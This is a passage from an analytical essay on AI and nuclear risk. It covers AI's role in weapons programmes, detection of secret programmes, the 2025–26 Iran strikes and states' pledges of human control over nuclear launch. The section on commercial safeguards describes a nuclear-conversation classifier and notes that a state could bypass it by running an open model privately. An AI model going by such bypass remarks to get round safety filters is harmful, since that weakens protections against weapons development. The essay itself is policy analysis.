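Williams praises AI for getting around a shortage of engineering talent, and compares Aires Tide with a British Second World War bomb that depended on one brilliant designer. If AI can stand in for scarce engineers in New Mexico, it may do so elsewhere, which is a reason for more concern. But the American engineers also had classified data, two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and an industry team that spent most of a year installing the model. A poor state starting in secret would have none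 of these. Still, North Korea built nuclear weapons before modern AI existed, so a determined government can overcome a lack of money and expertise.

### Safeguards in commercial models

AI companies cannot easily judge whether a chatbot's answers would help a weapons programme, because the relevant knowledge is classified. Their cooperation with the government began with testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that federal experts were checking whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The month before, President Biden had called for government agencies to test AI in classified settings.

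After a year of such tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share outside the government. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The company could not show the agency its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones to test the classifier. The agency checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

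In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts. The percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

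In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East made nuclear weapons a common topic. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic at first applied it to only part of Claude's traffic, and said it would share the method with other developers.

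These safeguards are most useful against individuals and small groups, who would find it hardest to get nuclear material. A government with a weapons programme could run an openly available model on its own computers, where no company would see its questions, or train a model on its own data. Company safeguards can slow some people down and alert the authorities to others, but controls on material and equipment remain the main obstacle for a state.

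### Finding secret programmes

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. Inspectors count declared material, check seals and cameras, take samples and study satellite images. AI could pick out the few hours of camera footage worth watching, or detect new construction near a declared site. The Federation of American Scientists' report recommends using AI to support verification as one way to reduce risk.

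The Energy Department wants AI models that would combine satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government data to find signs of a weapons programme, and would give analysts a file of evidence with a confidence score. The file could include trade records, since a secret programme often has to buy equipment abroad. The department expects the growth of civil nuclear power to produce many conflicting signals. A new reactor programme and the early stages of a weapons programme can look alike, especially if the state has not yet decided which it wants.

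Secret weapons sites are rare, so most of the software's flags would be false, as with missile warnings in ordinary times. If it examined 10,000 industrial sites, two of which belonged to secret programmes, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, inspectors could look into about a hundred places instead of 10,000. That would be very useful to them, but a state that used the list to choose targets would mostly attack sites that had no part in a secret programme.

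The United States badly misread such signs in Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors concluded that the tubes were for rockets and reported no sign that Iraq had revived its programme. The United States invaded anyway and found no such programme. AI trained on past suspicions might have repeated the analysts' mistake and attached a confidence score to it. Herbert Lin told Scientific American that many people think AI is "an oracle that can tell you truth", which it is not.

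Reliable detection could still remove a reason for war. In Fearon's account, a state may attack a rising rival because the rival cannot credibly promise to be restrained later. If other states could detect a broken promise early and clearly, they could rely more on such promises and wait instead of attacking. This works only if other governments trust the evidence. After the false American claims about Iraq's weapons, a confidence score from a classified American system would not persuade many of them, but they could question images and trade records that inspectors had checked. The Energy Department says it would share standardised findings that its partners could audit, though classified sources may limit how much it can show.

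The same information can make an attack look more feasible. If a state had five hidden sites and AI raised a rival's chance of finding each one from 70 to 95 per cent, its chance of finding all five would rise from 17 to 77 per cent. The rival might then expect a single campaign to end the programme, although bombing the sites would not destroy the knowledge of the people who worked there.

### The attacks on Iran

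Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft and missiles struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Finding these sites did not require AI, because Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, and inspectors had visited all three.

The dispute was about what Iran intended to do with its nuclear facilities. The day before Israel's attack, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to account for nuclear material. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said days after the attack began that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Israel's government said that Iran was dangerously close. Software that finds buildings and shipments could not have settled the dispute, because Iran could have had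 the same facilities whether or not it went on to build a weapon.

AI played some part in the attack itself. The Associated Press reported that month that Israeli officers had used it to sift intelligence when choosing people and sites to strike. This may have made the attack more effective, but it does not show that Israel would have held back without AI, or that AI contributed to Israel's estimate of how close Iran was to a weapon.

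The 2026 war went far beyond the nuclear programme. Published accounts of the Maven system do not establish what AI contributed, if anything, to the US government's judgement of the nuclear threat.

The attacks also made detection harder. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors left the country. In the following months, the agency could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Satellites could photograph lorries at a tunnel entrance, and AI could count them, but neither could show what the lorries carried.

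Preventive attacks may also strengthen the motive to build a weapon. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret and on a larger scale until the 1991 Gulf War. Other governments can see that Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, was attacked, while North Korea, which has them, was not. In 2025 Israel also killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. If AI systems came to hold more of the expertise such scientists have, killing scientists would delay a programme less.

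## Whether promises of human control hold

International inspectors check whether states without nuclear weapons keep their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most states that have nuclear weapons have promised that people will stay in control of them, whatever AI can do, but nobody inspects whether they keep this promise.

### Who has promised what

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States did so in a joint paper for an NPT conference in August 2022, promising to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A State Department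 official later asked China and Russia to make similar declarations, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording. This pledge is narrower than the one from 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

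The next month, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that using AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This policy is narrow in a different way, because it covers the steps after the president has decided, such as the crews' checks on an order, but not how he reaches the decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to the wider version, promising to keep a human in the loop, in all cases, for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

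The table gives the main statement from each nuclear-armed state. The last column shows how each voted on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems.

| State | Statement | What people are to control | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 joint paper; 2025 defence act; 2026 NPT report | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Against |
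| Britain | 2022 defence AI strategy; 2022 joint paper | Nuclear weapons "at all times", through political leaders | Against |
| France | 2022 joint paper, cited again in 2026 | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Against |
| China | 2024 statement with Biden; 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia | 2026 NPT report | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Against |
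| India | Statements at the UN in 2025 and 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN on military AI | Decisions on nuclear use | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | | Against |

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about controlling them would in effect confirm it. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces, by contrast, requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law leaves unclear whether a machine would launch that strike or officers would carry out standing orders.

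Writers count these pledges differently. The Arms Control Association counts any state that has publicly supported the principle of human control, which gives seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI in 2025, found only "just over half", which means five. The dates probably explain much of the gap, since India told the UN of its position in November 2025 and Russia's clearest statement on nuclear weapons came in 2026. The count also depends on what qualifies as a pledge. Pakistan says in its submission that it supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but says little about its own practice. Requiring each government to speak about its own weapons would exclude Pakistan and leave six.

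### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and put the subject on its agenda for 2026. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico assured the other delegations that it created no new mechanism.

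No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of Britain and the United States, France objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the same paragraph repeated the three states' pledge of human control.

Russia went further, telling the committee that AI and human control had no agreed definitions, so states could interpret any commitment differently (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Its delegate wanted the matter discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons. His point about definitions has some force, but Russia had itself opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Governments need to negotiate to agree on definitions, so requiring definitions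 first would prevent them from starting.

According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Israel explained its votes on other nuclear resolutions at both meetings but did not mention this one. Mennesson and Harjani report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers, and that Pakistan thought the resolution ignored dangers outside NC3 and differences in how states run and disclose their systems.

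Some supporters also had doubts. Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more detail on what human control means for nuclear weapons and on how AI might reduce the risk of war. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in trying to win over nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

The votes are weak evidence that any of these governments plans to automate a launch. They are stronger evidence that the nuclear powers do not want other states to write the rules. The United States said this openly about a companion resolution on military AI in general. It had voted for a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 it was one of only five states to vote against, and its delegation called attempts to determine the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" (Bjertén and Varella 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The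 reversal followed a change of president, and a pledge on nuclear weapons could be reversed in the same way.

At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

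### Private talks and the Shenzhen summit

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) have their own forum, the P5 process. Their officials met in Geneva in July 2024. At a meeting that China chaired, they agreed that discussing their nuclear doctrines would help avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to official statements collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

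It is less clear how far they have discussed AI. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice. In November the Russian outlet behind Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cited the same association as saying that the five were consulting in private on strategic stability and AI risks. Talks may have begun between July and November, or the five may be discussing AI without discussing how to keep the pledge.

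Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

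Bessent's version is broader than the Biden-Xi statement because it covers conventional operations, but it is less well documented. The 2024 pledge appears in nearly the same words in both governments' accounts, so either can hold the other to it. For the 2026 agreement, there is only Bessent's recollection in a television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

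The two presidents did sign a written declaration that day, together with Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published similar versions. The governments reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but published accounts of the declaration mention no commitment on AI. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

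### What a launch pledge leaves out

Suppose software classifies a heat signal as a missile, a language model summarises the evidence for the president, and a planning program ranks his options. He reads the summary, chooses the first option and gives the order. He has kept the promise Biden and Xi made, although software produced everything he knew about the attack and every option he considered.

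The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France also covers actions that inform a decision about using nuclear weapons, but only "critical" ones, and each government decides for itself which those are. The United States already uses machine learning in its missile-warning software and evidently sees no conflict with its promise. A person may supervise that software, but automation bias makes the supervision less effective.

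"Human control" can also mean different things. The Pentagon describes a person as "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until that person authorises it, and "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself unless that person stops it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a government might mean either. They add that definitions of NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) vary too. In China the term refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the American definition also includes warning, planning and the management of forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same pledge of human control over NC3 but apply it to different equipment.

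A leader could switch on an automatic system and still say that he had kept control. Russia told the NPT conference in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the Urals command post, says that Russia can retaliate in a mode in which nobody makes the final decision. Both statements can be true if the decisive judgement is the decision to turn that mode on.

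A pledge about nuclear use would also not cover conventional weapons, such as an autonomous drone that could damage a radar or command post serving nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Indian officers have denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site, but Pakistan's leaders would have had to judge India's intentions from where the missiles landed.

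When strikes come quickly, human approval can become a formality even if everyone follows the rules. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Ten officers dividing the targets and working all 24 hours could have spent about 14 minutes on each. Planners may have approved many targets in advance, which would have allowed more time, but then perhaps no one checked current images before the strikes.

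It is also hard to tell from approval records whether an officer checked the recommendations. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an officer who catches every error still has a 61 per cent chance of approving 500 in a row, which leaves the same record as approving them all unread.

### What the remedies would do

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the promise of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to act before they integrate AI recklessly into nuclear operations. Most of the proposed measures deal with only one part of the problem, and several would somewhat slow the states that adopt them.

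**Safety reviews.** A government can ask people outside the chain of command to look for ways its nuclear systems might fail, including through AI. The United States commissioned such a review in 1990, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. A state can do this without trusting its rivals or showing them anything. Kimball would go further and have military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. These reviews can find hidden dependencies, such as a briefing that rests on a chatbot's summary, but a government can ignore the findings.

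Pravda.Ru describes proposals to keep analytical AI off the networks that carry launch orders. Intelligence would reach command centres through "data diodes", devices that pass data in only one direction, and a person would have to handle it on arrival. A faulty or hacked program could then mislead officers but could not send an order itself. Kimball's "firebreaks", which would automatically block AI actions that would lead to nuclear escalation, have a similar purpose.

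Keeping nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) separate would conflict with the Pentagon's plan to connect it with its other networks. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* criticises that plan for further entangling nuclear and conventional forces.

**Risk thresholds.** Saltini and Pan want states to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and to judge each combination of AI and older equipment against it, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. This would address the complaint that the UN resolution ignored AI's benefits, because a state could adopt any software that lowered the risk. The maximum would have to be very low. If each of nine states had a one in 1,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 36 per cent. If each state's annual chance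 were one in 100,000, it would be less than half a per cent.

Nobody could confirm the lower figure from experience, because it would take about 300,000 years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident of it. Engineers would have to estimate the risk with event trees, which handle human failures poorly and so are more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that either is safe. Drills would help with the human part. If an officer approved all 20 errors planted in a drill, that would show a failure to catch errors, which 500 routine approvals would not reveal.

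Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans that call for prompt retaliation. Doing so would do more than any rule about software to make human approval meaningful, because a president who can wait a day can ask where a warning came from and who has checked it. This is also harder to agree on than a software rule, since only a state that trusts its hidden forces to survive an attack can risk waiting.

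**Launch notification.** The United States and Russia notify each other before certain missile launches, as do Russia and China. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three could join one arrangement. China has turned down requests for new agreements but voluntarily gave notice of the missiles it test-fired into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

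Advance notice of a launch would give officers a reason to think it is harmless, which a warning system's sensors cannot provide. A government planning an attack could announce a test as cover, so officers would still need to check where the missile was going.

The United States and Russia also have nuclear risk reduction centres that work around the clock. Washington used its centre on 11 September 2001 to reassure Moscow that American forces had not gone on alert against Russia. China has no equivalent, and one could be used to report that an AI system had malfunctioned or a drone had strayed. Such a message helps only if the other side believes it, which is a reason to use the channel often for small matters.

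Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes that one side tell its rival which of the rival's systems worry it, including AI systems, so that the rival can correct any mistakes. This takes little effort and reveals few secrets, because each side talks about the other's forces. The rival has an interest in calming fears even when they are justified, so its corrections would need some supporting evidence.

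### Software cannot be counted

Older arms control relied on objects that are large, slow to build and visible from space. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited Russia and the United States to a total of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each and let inspectors visit bases to count them. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks China might voluntarily accept the same limit, since it would be unlikely to have that many, but warns that a voluntary limit could become unstable without formal verification.

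A program is much harder to check than a missile. A government could show inspectors one version and install another after they left. Handing over the code might expose a weakness, and the code of a large machine-learning model does not reveal how the model will behave in a crisis. Inspectors could more plausibly check physical arrangements, for example that no cable connects an analytical system to a launch network, or that a console needs two people to operate it. But they would have to enter some of a country's most secret buildings, and they could still miss a second connection.

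Domestic auditors with security clearances could see much more. Their findings might reassure a legislature, but a rival has little reason to trust auditors its adversary appointed.

The difficulty of checking promises of human control matters less for the one an aggressor would most want to break. A leader who automates his nuclear forces to frighten others has to tell them, so they would know he had broken his pledge without needing inspectors. Automation can be useful in secret for other purposes, such as ensuring retaliation, processing warnings faster or finding an enemy's submarines, and promises about these would be the hardest to check.

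### Promises that nobody can check

The best historical case for such promises dates from the autumn of 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Without a treaty or inspections, the two sides withdrew thousands of warheads from ships and forward bases. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, but most of the withdrawal took place.

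The Chatham House article, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP reprinted, makes a similar case for the Biden-Xi statement, which it says reduced concern that a major power might automate the launch decision and showed that Washington and Beijing could agree on something in this field. Within a government, an officer can also cite such a pledge when objecting to a contractor's proposal, and a later leader who wants to drop it has to explain why. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, recalled on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists at first asked why they needed to discuss AI when they had so many other problems. Negotiating the statement with China at least made officials consider the question.

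The case against relying on such promises rests on the precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention provided for no inspections, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The United States had already closed its own programme. The unverified ban gave the Soviet programme cover while restraining the side that meant to comply. A government that believed a rival's promise about AI might likewise fail to protect itself against a system the rival had built in secret.

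The two cases differ in how much the promise required leaders to give up. In 1991 both leaders had their own reasons to bring the weapons home, above all the fear of losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up. The Soviet biologists' superiors thought they had something to gain by cheating. A promise to keep the launch decision in human hands resembles the first case, because leaders are reluctant to give up that authority and would mostly keep it without a pledge, so the promise is likely to hold but would change little. A promise to limit AI in warning, advice or targeting would require governments to give up an advantage they want, so they would be more tempted to cheat or to read the words narrowly.

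Better technology may make even the promise of human control over launch harder to keep. One question on ChinaTalk was what happens when AI outperforms people at tasks that governments have insisted humans do. If software identified missiles far more reliably than any officer, letting the officer overrule it would start to look like a source of error.

### Accidents and aggression

Human control does little to restrain an aggressor, because the people in control are the aggressors. A president ordered the 2026 attack on Iran, and commanders approved its targets. Bessent's rule against launching major operations without human involvement would have permitted the whole attack.

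Reviews, separate networks and risk thresholds are all meant to prevent launches that nobody intended. They also address one kind of deliberate attack, a first strike by a government that wrongly believes its enemy is about to fire. Advance notice of missile tests and longer decision times make that mistake less likely, and matter most to states whose forces are vulnerable.

Two measures would address aggression more directly. One is a promise never to automate the launch of nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, which would increase the diplomatic damage to a state that used a machine to hold conquered land. A ruler who is losing a war and fears for his life would probably accept that damage, but others might not. The other is Kimball's proposal that nuclear-armed states agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A state that sincerely agreed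 would give up using nuclear threats for conquest, automated or not. China has proposed a related rule, that the five recognised nuclear powers promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Critics rightly say this is unenforceable, because nothing could stop a leader from breaking the promise in a war, but a government that had made it would find it harder to begin a war by threatening nuclear use.

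Reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war could also make an aggressor bolder, since an unintended war would be less of a worry. This effect is probably small, because a government that seizes territory from a nuclear-armed state or its ally still has to fear deliberate retaliation. The possibility of emboldening aggressors is therefore a poor reason to accept a higher risk of accidental nuclear war than necessary.
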